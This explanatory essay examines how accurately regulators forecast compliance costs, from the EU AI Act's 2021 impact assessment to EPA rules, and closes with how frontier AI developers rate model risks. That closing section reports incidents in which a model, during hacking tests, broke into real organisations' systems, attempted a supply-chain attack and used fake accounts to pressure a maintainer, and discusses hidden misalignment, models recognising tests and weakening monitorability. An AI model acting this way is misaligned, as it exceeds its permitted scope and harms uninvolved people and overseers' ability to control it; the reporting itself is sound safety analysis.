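The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence according to risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes transparency duties on others, such as chatbots. The most expensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, for example safety components in critical infrastructure, whose providers must keep records, control the quality of their data and allow human oversight. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the Act in April 2021.

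EU officials predicted that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk and that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million in total. Both predictions can in principle be checked against later evidence. According to the regulatory information service DataGuidance, an earlier study for the Commission estimated compliance costs of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17 percent of the investment, with separate amounts for training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and accuracy.

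The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank that opposed the AI Act, used the Commission's assessment and other analyses to estimate a far higher cost. The Commission quoted the estimate as more than €10 billion a year by 2025, at least 20 times the Commission's own highest total. The news site Tech Monitor reported that the think tank also expected AI investment in Europe to fall by 20 percent. A Commission official replied that the think tank had greatly overestimated how many systems the strict rules would cover.

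The second disagreement was about quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to show that it follows the rules. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank whose researchers worked on the Commission's study, estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product, which is roughly CEPS's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. CEPS objected that only firms without such a system would pay the full amount.

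The Commission left this cost out. Its staff argued that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). ITIF is the American think tank to which the Center for Data Innovation belongs.

An invented example shows how much depends on these two assumptions. Suppose firms sell 50,000 AI systems in the EU, and each high-risk system costs €30,000 a year to keep compliant. The total is €75 million a year if 5 percent of the systems are high-risk and €225 million if 15 percent are. If 10 percent are high-risk, the total is €150 million. Suppose each of those systems comes from a different firm, and a third of the firms need a new quality management system. Setting these up would add about €320 million at CEPS's lowest estimate. The assumption that most firms already have a quality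 management system can therefore matter more than whether the high-risk share is 5 or 15 percent.

German officials made a similar assumption about record-keeping under the minimum wage, and it proved wrong. The AI Act assumption may be more accurate, since makers of medical devices or machinery often need quality management systems anyway. The assumption is less plausible for a small software company that has never sold a regulated product.

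### How many systems are high-risk

The range of 5 to 15 percent is better described as an assumption than a measurement, because officials had no register of AI systems to count and the law that would define the category did not exist yet. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in the 2021 assessment or in its later guidelines. Lawmakers decided in the abstract which uses were risky, and the Act leaves the firms that provide or use a system to assess part of the concrete risk.

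Before the AI Act was final, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, doubted the forecast share of AI systems that would count as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he pointed to the broad definition of high-risk systems and asked Parliament's staff for a substitute assessment. He cited the forecast as 10 percent, the midpoint of its range.

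The final wording makes a count difficult. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study that gave practitioners a web-based tool for classifying their systems, describes applying the rules as far from straightforward. If two competent people can put the same system in different classes, a survey of firms will measure how those firms read the law as well as which systems they have. Firms also have a reason to prefer the lower class, which spares them most of the duties.

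Even an accurate survey could be hard to compare with the forecast, because the forecast is a percentage of all AI systems. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 AI systems were high-risk when officials made their estimate. If firms later offer 500,000 systems and 20,000 are high-risk, the share has fallen from 10 to 4 percent, and the forecast looks too high. But the number of systems that must comply has quadrupled, and so has the total cost. The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, which should make their number easier to find than their share.

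General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, make counting even harder because they can perform many different tasks. A company that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants is putting AI to a high-risk use, even if nobody sold it a recruitment system.

General-purpose AI models played little part in the 2021 forecast, which followed a proposal that sorted AI by its intended use. The Council and Parliament later added a chapter on these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The 2021 cost estimates therefore do not cover that chapter, including developers' duty to assess their most capable models.

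According to a report for the UK government, the study behind the forecast calculated only compliance costs. It did not estimate whether small firms would suffer more than large ones, whether customers would pay higher prices, what the banned uses of AI would have been worth, or whether people would trust AI more.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Officials expected harmonised standards to turn the Act's general requirements into technical instructions. A firm that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026. Commission staff therefore could not have meant systems built to this standard when they said in 2021 that most firms already had quality management systems.

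In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, the European Commission warned that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities could significantly increase compliance costs. The 2021 cost estimate did not account for this. A firm that has to work out with its own lawyers how to meet a requirement pays more than one that can follow a published checklist.

Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start in August 2028. The new law also simplifies smaller organisations' duties and adds bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual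 intimate deepfakes, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE.

The European Parliament stresses in its press release *AI Act* (2026) that the Omnibus keeps the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little has changed but considers this a failure, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. If they are right, the 2021 forecast still describes most of the high-risk duties, though smaller firms should now pay less than officials assumed.

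This is how the predictions stood in early December 2026:

| Prediction from 2021 | Position |
|---|---|
| 5–15% of AI systems are high-risk | Too early to judge |
| Compliance costs €100–500 million in total | Too early to judge |
| An average AI product costs €30,000 a year to keep compliant | Too early to judge |
| Most AI companies already have quality management systems | Too early to judge; the first EU standard is two months old |
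| Harmonised standards spell out the requirements | Wrong on timing; most are still unfinished |
| Compliance costs more than €10 billion a year by 2025 (Center for Data Innovation) | Wrong for 2025, because the high-risk duties did not apply |

The Commission's critic was wrong about 2025 because lawmakers and standards bodies took longer than expected. This does not show that the Commission was right, since the delay is not evidence of how much the duties will cost once they apply. Firms have probably spent some money on preparing, but early spending is a poor guide to the final cost because some of them prepared for requirements that were later postponed or simplified.

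### When the object of the forecast changes

The GDPR began to apply six years after officials forecast its effects, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after their forecast. The 2012 GDPR assessment itself describes how much can change in such a period, quoting a study which noted that the internet had moved from university laboratories into 56 percent of European homes since the Commission first proposed the old data protection directive in 1990. Yet officials calculated the cost of keeping the old rules from the number of businesses in 2008 and from surveys of cross-border trade at about the same time.

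Changes in AI technology altered the AI Act itself as well as the baseline for assessing it. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, so an evaluator could already measure its costs to firms, but the 2021 assessment has no estimate to compare them with. It estimated the costs of the high-risk duties, but there are no outcomes yet to check those estimates against. Dividing the 2021 forecast by the Act's total cost in 2029 would make a ratio below 1 unfairly likely, because the total would include a chapter the forecasters never assessed.

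A fairer test would redo the 2021 calculation for the law that finally applied, using the original hourly rates, and compare the result with what firms spent. The difference between the original and recalculated forecasts would show the effect of changes to the law, and the difference between the recalculated forecast and actual spending would be forecasting error. This only works if the Commission keeps the original spreadsheet and someone records the number of high-risk systems when the duties start. Even those records may not be enough to check the predicted share of AI systems that are high-risk, because nobody counted the AI systems of 2021 and the term now covers products that hardly existed then.

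## Why the predictions miss

Lawmakers who add a chapter to a law after officials have costed it will make the forecast wrong, however good it was. Most misses have less obvious causes, and finding them means going back to what the officials assumed. Two groups of economists have done this for more than a few rules. Harrington and colleagues proposed five reasons why regulators had overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, but thought their sample too small to rank the reasons. Fraas and colleagues read 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules and sorted the reasons for the gaps between forecast and outcome:

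| Reason for the gap | Rules affected (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Wrong baseline | 8 |
| Misjudged innovation | 6 |
| Engineering models that left out how firms would react | 4 |
| Changes to the rule after the EPA had issued it | 4 |
| Ignored market power, or firms that own several plants | 3 |
| Ignored problems of the transition | 3 |
| Misjudged trading and similar options | 2 |
| No explanation for at least part of the gap | 9 |

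Most of the rules appear in several rows. The last row is a reason for caution, because the researchers could not fully explain the gap for most of the rules. Their evidence is also uneven, because 11 of the 28 studies cover the acid rain programme alone. Two of the three researchers work at the EPA, and they wrote or co-wrote three of the studies. The evidence suggests that forecasts were too high for five rules and too low for four, often for only part of a rule's cost. The researchers drew no general conclusion about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

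### Innovation and firms' choices

EPA analysts normally price equipment that some firms already use and assume that the others will install it. Under 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in a different way or with a different mix of methods than the agency expected. In 2004, for example, the EPA limited toxic fumes from the paint shops of car factories. It expected most plants to install equipment that treats the fumes, but carmakers mostly switched to paints that give off less, which was much cheaper. The agency had acknowledged that switching would be cheaper and had estimated the cost of changing the main paints about right, but it misjudged how many plants would do it.

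In an older and more extreme case, US regulators considered a limit on traces of the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle. The estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers found ways to meet it and destroyed three.

Equipment also gets cheaper as manufacturers learn to make it. Oosterhuis and colleagues cite two Dutch studies which found that the cost of most environmental technologies fell by 4 to 10 percent a year. At that rate, a forecast based on today's prices would be 1.5 to 2.9 times the actual cost after ten years, even if everything else in it was right. After two years, when German statisticians usually re-measure, it would be only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high and would count as accurate. This effect would therefore barely show up in the German data, even for rules about equipment, and many German rules concern paperwork.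 The evidence for falling prices as a cause comes from the pooled studies and the cases, including CFCs and sulphur dioxide.

Forecasters have the most trouble when a rule lets firms choose how to comply, because they can only price the methods they know. This probably helps explain why regulators overestimated the costs of nearly all the permit markets and similar schemes that Harrington and colleagues studied. One EPA rule for pulp mills let each mill meet a single limit for the whole site instead of one for each unit. The EPA left this option out of its forecast, but about a quarter of the mills used it, and their investment costs were about 25 percent lower than forecast.

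Companies that are free to choose how they comply can also choose expensive options. The EPA let power stations trade permits for nitrogen oxides and expected one type of equipment to make up two thirds of the new capacity, but it made up less than a tenth. Power companies whose prices the state sets tended to choose equipment that is costly to build, because they can recover the investment from their customers.

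Officials who try to allow for innovation may expect too much of it. For the renewable fuel rule, the EPA assumed that producers would soon make large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They did not, so fuel companies had to buy other biofuels. The later CFC forecast and the German fuel ordinance seem to have gone wrong in a similar way. Innovation usually makes cost forecasts too high, but applying a standard discount to every forecast would make some too low.

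Delay makes early cost forecasts look less accurate than they were. Industry protests often postpone a rule, and engineers can use the extra time to find cheaper methods. When the rule finally takes effect, the early estimate looks too high, but Harrington and colleagues point out that it may have been about right for a rule that took effect immediately.

### Baselines and numbers of cases

Fraas and colleagues found that wrong baselines affected more rules than innovation did, although innovation gets most of the attention. The EPA's analysis of the renewable fuel rule relied on a single forecast of energy prices, in which petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022. Under that forecast, replacing petrol with ethanol would save a lot of money. But the two prices stayed close together, so most of the expected saving probably never happened.

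An official who predicts the price of a car correctly can still be wrong about whether it saves the driver money, because that also depends on the fuel price. In an example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, a hybrid car costs €1,200 a year more than an ordinary one and saves 1,000 litres of petrol. The driver loses €400 a year if petrol costs €0.80 a litre and gains €800 if it costs €2.

Baseline errors can go in either direction, sometimes for the same rule. When the EPA estimated what Californian strawberry growers would lose without the soil fumigant methyl bromide, it used the national average yield per acre, which is well below California's, so its cost forecast was too high. But it also seems to have underestimated how far existing state rules would stop growers from combining some of the substitutes, and so how hard switching would be.

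In the rules that Harrington and colleagues studied, every baseline problem made the forecast too high, probably in part because official data lag behind. If a firm has already installed a filter without the agency knowing, the agency will count it as a future cost of the rule. Pollution that is already falling for other reasons has the same effect. About two million tons of the cut in American sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

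Officials can also get the number of cases wrong by leaving some out. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of five US rules on hazardous waste. For three of the rules, the EPA's forecasts left out waste such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, because the agency had no data and was unsure whether the rules would cover it. The rules did cover it, and the EPA later exempted it for an estimated saving of $200 million, which is roughly the cost the original forecasts had missed.

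The German data are the best evidence on numbers of cases, because the statisticians check the number separately from the cost per case. Ministries made errors in both directions, missing many truck inspections but counting some of the insurers' data collection more than once. The data are weaker on baselines, because re-measurement mostly doesn't test them. The statisticians could tell that employers had not been keeping records of working time only because they asked about changes.

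### Incomplete compliance

Cost forecasts generally assume that every firm complies. If some do not, total spending and benefits will both be lower than forecast, and the lower spending can hide an underestimate of what it costs a firm to comply. Suppose a ministry expects 100 plants to spend €1 million each, but the work costs €1.4 million per plant and 40 plants obtain exemptions or ignore the rule. The total is €84 million instead of €100 million, so the forecast looks too high, although the ministry underestimated the cost of complying by almost 30 percent.

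The pooled studies contain several such rules, including OSHA's coke oven limit. The EPA's 1998 locomotive rule is another. The agency expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance engines to the new standard within ten years, because they normally rebuilt engines that often. They rebuilt only 6 percent, perhaps to put off the expense. The cost per engine was probably higher than forecast for some types.

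Diesel cars show that firms can also comply on paper without delivering the benefit.

German statisticians may find noncompliance hard to detect because, as Oosterhuis and colleagues note, a firm that ignores a rule is unlikely to say so in an interview. If the statisticians multiply the time reported by firms that comply by the total number of firms covered, they will overestimate the rule's actual cost, and a forecast that assumed full compliance will look accurate. Data collected for other purposes, such as wage records, are less vulnerable to this problem.

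### Errors that come from the procedure

Officials can also produce a misleading forecast by following procedures correctly. US agencies often propose a strict rule, expecting to soften it after comments from industry. Harrington and colleagues cite a review in which the agency made cost-saving changes to all 12 rules while preparing them. If the agency doesn't update its estimate, it publishes the cost of a stricter rule than the one it adopts.

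It is unclear how often estimates miss late changes to a rule. Some changes come only days before publication, without any input from the agency's economists, but the researchers called their evidence that the estimates miss these changes anecdotal. In the EU, the direction of the changes is less predictable because Parliament and the Council may also make a proposal stricter, as they did with the Euro 5 limit on nitrogen oxides. The German yearly totals do not separate the effects of the German parliament's changes from forecasting errors.

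Predictions also miss because some laws lead agencies to estimate a maximum cost instead of the most likely one. Several US environmental laws require the EPA to base its limits on the "best available" technology or something similar, so the agency has to identify a technology that works and estimate its cost. Firms may meet the limit in any way they like and will use that technology only if nothing else is cheaper, which makes the estimate a ceiling. Agencies also have a reason to avoid low estimates, because a court may strike down a rule if its cost was underestimated. Officials in the EPA's wastewater division told researchers that they normally aimed for an upper bound.

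Many overestimates of this kind are not forecasting errors, because the agency never meant the figure as its best guess, but they would appear as errors in the pooled studies. They should be rare in Germany, where the official guidance is to give a realistic picture. The lack of a clear pattern in the German errors is consistent with this, although the German rules also differ from the American ones in other ways.

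If an agency underestimates a cost, the firms that will have to pay have a strong reason to complain, and the agency may correct the figure. Nobody has a comparable reason to point out an overestimate. OSHA overestimated the cost of its formaldehyde rule because it overlooked an important substitute, and Harrington and colleagues think industry would probably have made sure the agency corrected an underestimate.

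A study of the EPA's limits on industrial waste water in the 1970s found that almost all detailed comments came from the affected industries. Between the first draft and the final rule, the EPA loosened the limits but raised its cost estimates. The higher estimates may have been more accurate if the early ones were too low, so the changes show that industry put pressure on the EPA, but not that this pressure biased the estimates.

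Better evidence comes from OMB's sample, in which all the largest known errors in cost forecasts were overestimates. One would expect this if industry complaints led regulators to correct the worst underestimates before adopting rules, though governments backing down from very expensive rules could produce the same pattern.

### Who gains from a wrong figure

Regulated firms know more about their costs than anyone else, supply much of the data behind regulators' estimates, and often gain if those estimates are high. The International Chemical Secretariat (2004), which campaigns for stricter rules on chemicals, concluded that trade associations systematically inflate cost estimates to fight regulation, and it returned to the theme in *Cry Wolf* (2015). But a long list of high forecasts does not prove that firms inflate them on purpose, because honest firms would overestimate too. A company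 has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply with a rule that may still change, so its analyst quotes the price of equipment already on sale.

The best evidence that firms deliberately overstate costs is that oil companies told regulators the renewable fuel rule was costly and told investors it was routine. However, studies of British air quality policy and EU environmental laws examined many industry forecasts and found little or no sign that firms had knowingly falsified them. This is weak evidence of honesty, because intent is hard to find in published documents.

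A better way to separate strategy from caution may be to compare industry's cost forecasts for pollution taxes with its forecasts for tradable permits. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1977 argument by the economist Evan Kwerel that a firm's incentive to misstate its costs depends on the kind of rule. If the government plans a tax, it will set a higher one when it thinks cutting pollution is expensive, so firms gain by understating the cost. If it plans to issue tradable permits, it will issue more of them when it thinks cutting pollution is expensive, so firms gain by overstating the cost. A merely cautious firm would give a high figure in both cases.

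Some companies have reason to prefer a low cost estimate. Companies that sell pollution controls may understate costs to open up a market, and a firm that owns the patent on a substitute may welcome a ban on its competitors' product. Oosterhuis and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from several such sources.

The effect of firms' figures is clearest where industry and a regulator forecast the same cost. In the pooled studies, it is mixed with the effects of innovation and caution, which push predictions in the same direction. It may not appear in German re-measurements at all, because firms also supply much of the later data. If they exaggerated both times, the forecast would look accurate.

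Officials' own interests can affect their estimates. Those who want a rule adopted gain from low cost estimates and high benefit estimates, but those who fear a lawsuit or a fight with industry are safer with high cost estimates. Simpson adds that nobody needs to estimate costs carefully if the rule would pass the cost-benefit test anyway. Harrington and colleagues reject the idea that American agencies systematically underestimate costs out of self-interest, because they found no such pattern in their data.

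That only rules out a large effect. Suppose innovation makes a forecast 40 percent too high and officials then cut it by 20 percent. The published figure will still be 12 percent too high (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12), and the result will show no sign of the cut. Fraas and colleagues did not examine officials' motives because they could not test them with their 28 studies. OMB's finding on overestimated benefits does not settle the matter either, since the winner's curse and the assumption of full compliance could also explain it.

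Public construction projects, by comparison, usually cost more than forecast. A 1992 study by Don Pickrell of urban rail projects in eight US areas found that local officials had grossly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs, which helped them win federal subsidies that favoured rail over buses. The agency and contractors behind a construction project both want it to go ahead, but firms that have to obey a rule usually do not want it, so they challenge low cost estimates.

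Forecasts of savings seem to need more suspicion than forecasts of costs. When a ministry promises savings, the people who would complain about an underestimated cost have less reason to object. The predicted savings from Austria's insurance merger, the German fuel ordinance and the GDPR all look too high, although nobody has measured the GDPR saving.

Germany's "one in, one out" target can be used to test whether ministries' interests distort their forecasts. The target excludes the cost of implementing EU law, which came to €550 million according to the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat's *Jahresbericht 2019 des Nationalen Normenkontrollrates* (2019). A ministry therefore gains nothing under the target by understating the cost of an EU-derived rule. If the target distorts forecasts, they should be lower, relative to the later cost, for purely national rules than for EU-derived ones.

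Officials have little to gain from finding any of these errors. Simpson notes that checking an old forecast can at best prove they did their job, and otherwise it embarrasses them. The US road-safety agency regularly checks its rules after adoption while the EPA rarely does, according to *Regulatory Policy*, and OMB thought the road-safety agency's forecasts were the most accurate. Regular checking may have helped, but accidents are also easier to count than the effects of pollution. Even researchers who want to check a rule often lack data on individual plants and a credible baseline, as *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* reports of the EPA's own attempt to review five rules.

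The table lists the direction in which each cause pushes a cost forecast and where the evidence for it comes from:

| Cause | Cost forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen innovation | Too high; too low if officials expect too much | Pooled studies and cases; German checks come too early |
| Wrong baseline | Either; mostly too high in older US rules | Pooled studies and cases; German data show it only in part |
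| Wrong number of cases | Either | Best in German data; also pooled studies |
| Incomplete compliance | Total too high, even if unit cost is too low; benefits too high | Pooled studies and cases; German interviews may miss it |
| Rule changes after the forecast | Mostly too high in the US; either in the EU | Cases and anecdotes; mixed into German totals |
| Maximum instead of best estimate | Too high | US laws and officials' accounts; unlikely in Germany |
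| One-sided correction | Too high | Indirect, from the largest errors in OMB's sample |
| Firms' own figures | Usually too high | Cases; little proof of intent; German checks may miss it |
| Ministries' interest in their proposal | Costs too low, savings and benefits too high | Pooled studies for benefits, with other explanations; a few German and Austrian cases |
| No reward for checking | No direction of its own | The small number of checks everywhere |

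## How the risks of frontier AI models are forecast before release

The European Commission's 2021 forecast for the AI Act left out general-purpose models. Companies that build the most capable of these, known as frontier AI models, forecast the risks themselves before release. Like a ministry defending its own proposal, a company has an interest in the result, because a high risk rating can delay its product. But unlike a ministry with a law, the company can run the model thousands of times before customers use it.

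### From tests to a published rating

Developers run two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to get harmful work out of it, such as finding a security hole in a program and writing code to exploit it. Behaviour tests measure what the model tends to do by itself, such as how often it cheats on a programming task when there is an easy way to do so.

A developer's safety framework sets out which test results require which safeguards. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of one of the company's publications, the policy covers dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, and misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. The threshold for AI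 research was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses similar categories. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), its assessment of the GPT-6.2 models covers biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges the safeguards to be sufficient. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. In the public version, Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers questions on some dangerous topics. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, has some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable's safeguards to be cautious and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions.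 That figure shows how often the safeguards interrupt users, but the risk depends on how many dangerous requests get past them, which is much harder to estimate because attackers keep looking for new ways around them.

The developer publishes its results and judgement in a system card, a long document about one new model. Anthropic changed its method in February 2026. It now relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, and it regularly publishes a risk report on all its models, according to *Section 2* of the same online summary. An overall assessment can include evidence that nobody thought of when setting the thresholds, but it is harder to check afterwards because people can disagree for a long time about whether a "low" risk turned out to be low.

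A developer can withhold a model from general release even when its safety framework does not require it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic explained that it would not make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. The company based this decision on a separate judgement about the model's hacking abilities.

### How one model got its rating

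Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how a developer turns test results into risk ratings. Anthropic concluded that the models had crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that they had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. In hacking tests, the models matched or beat Mythos 5. On alignment, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

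The weapons rating is fairly simple, because test results either cross a threshold or do not. The alignment rating takes more steps, since no single test can show whether a model will one day act against its developers. The argument for it is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It consists of eight claims, and these are the main ones:

| Claim about Anthropic's models | Anthropic's judgement |
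|---|---|
| They have strong abilities to do harm undetected | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
| They have severe misalignment that shows in most situations and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or shows only in some situations | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that shows in most situations | Somewhat likely |

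Four separate arguments support the "very unlikely" in the third row, though each alone supports a less confident rating. Experience with earlier Claude models and Anthropic's alignment tests each support rating severe hidden misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and the way Anthropic trained these particular models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10 percent, and each of three other arguments cuts the odds to a third. If the three are independent, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do in use, they count as only one argument, and the chance is about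 3.6 percent. Anthropic makes these claims in words rather than numbers, but it lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A risk rating can also inherit errors from an earlier one. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which predates the September card, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk because Fable 5 did, and Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This reasoning is sensible if the Fable 5 rating was right, but if that rating was wrong, the Opus 5 rating was too, and readers could not tell from either card.

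METR, which tests AI models independently, reviewed the alignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find gaps in its argument but not incidents the developer missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

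Anthropic raised the rating and attributed the change to incidents that came to light over the summer, not to new test results for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1.

### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The EU asks developers for more explicit forecasts. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed while Meta refused.

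Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They then compare it with risk tiers they defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests.

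The Code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far, and to explain its assumptions. This forecast is unusually easy to check, because a model either exceeds that tier in the predicted period or does not.

After release, companies must keep monitoring the model, for example by collecting user feedback and giving independent evaluators access. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and update their risk reports. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore check the accuracy of the date forecasts, but outsiders may never see them.

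### How capability forecasts have fared

Other people have made dated forecasts of AI capabilities in public. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them in October, including his own:

| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
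| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| The same (Todd) | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

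Most of the forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political events, were among the furthest off, as was the general public. AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most people did. He predicted that AI would have solved 32 percent of the problems by the end of 2026, and by September it had solved 94 percent.

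Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent looks tiny, but it doubles the score, and another doubling over the same period adds twice as many points. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will be far too low within a few years.

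Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI progress leading to superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of its predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a development that the scenario expected after a year takes about a year and a half. Todd estimates the pace at 70 to 90 percent and considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. He also notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

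Todd's table is weaker evidence than its number of rows suggests, because he chose the forecasts, several are his own, and the faster trend since 2024 can alone explain most of the misses. Scores in mathematics and programming also don't measure whether a model can help build a weapon. But a developer that has to predict when its models will cross a threshold faces the same trend. If it expects them to cross in 2028 and they cross in 2026, its safeguards may not be ready.

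There is some evidence of the same error in safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how easily people can monitor them. Its researchers conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

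### What the models did

The incidents that changed Anthropic's rating happened during tests of the models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, as was then their standard practice, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

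The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no harm.

Anthropic found four more cases in its own records. In each, an evaluation partner's test told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and the model broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard the cases were to find. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not notice until August, while collecting material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts with internet access. Those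 contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious.

One of these incidents took place months before Anthropic gave a very low alignment risk rating to Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The evidence was in the company's records, but nobody had looked for it.

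The rating concerned the risk of catastrophe, and none of the incidents came close to one, so they do not prove it wrong. Anthropic argues that the models were only trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they did. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

That argument is reasonable for most customers, but the follow-up experiments weaken it. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.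 This suggests that mistaking the situation for a simulation was only part of the cause.

The two sets of incidents also occurred at very different rates. Anthropic's first search found three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while AISI had nine in 43, or about one in five. The tests, the models and the definition of an incident all differed, so neither rate is wrong. But to predict how often a model will misbehave after release, a developer has to decide which situations resemble ordinary use, and that choice can change the forecast by a factor of thousands.

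### Predicting rare behaviour from a small sample

Even a realistic test can be too small. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations. A test with 1,000 conversations will show no sign of it about nine times out of ten. After release, with 10 million conversations, it will happen about 1,000 times.

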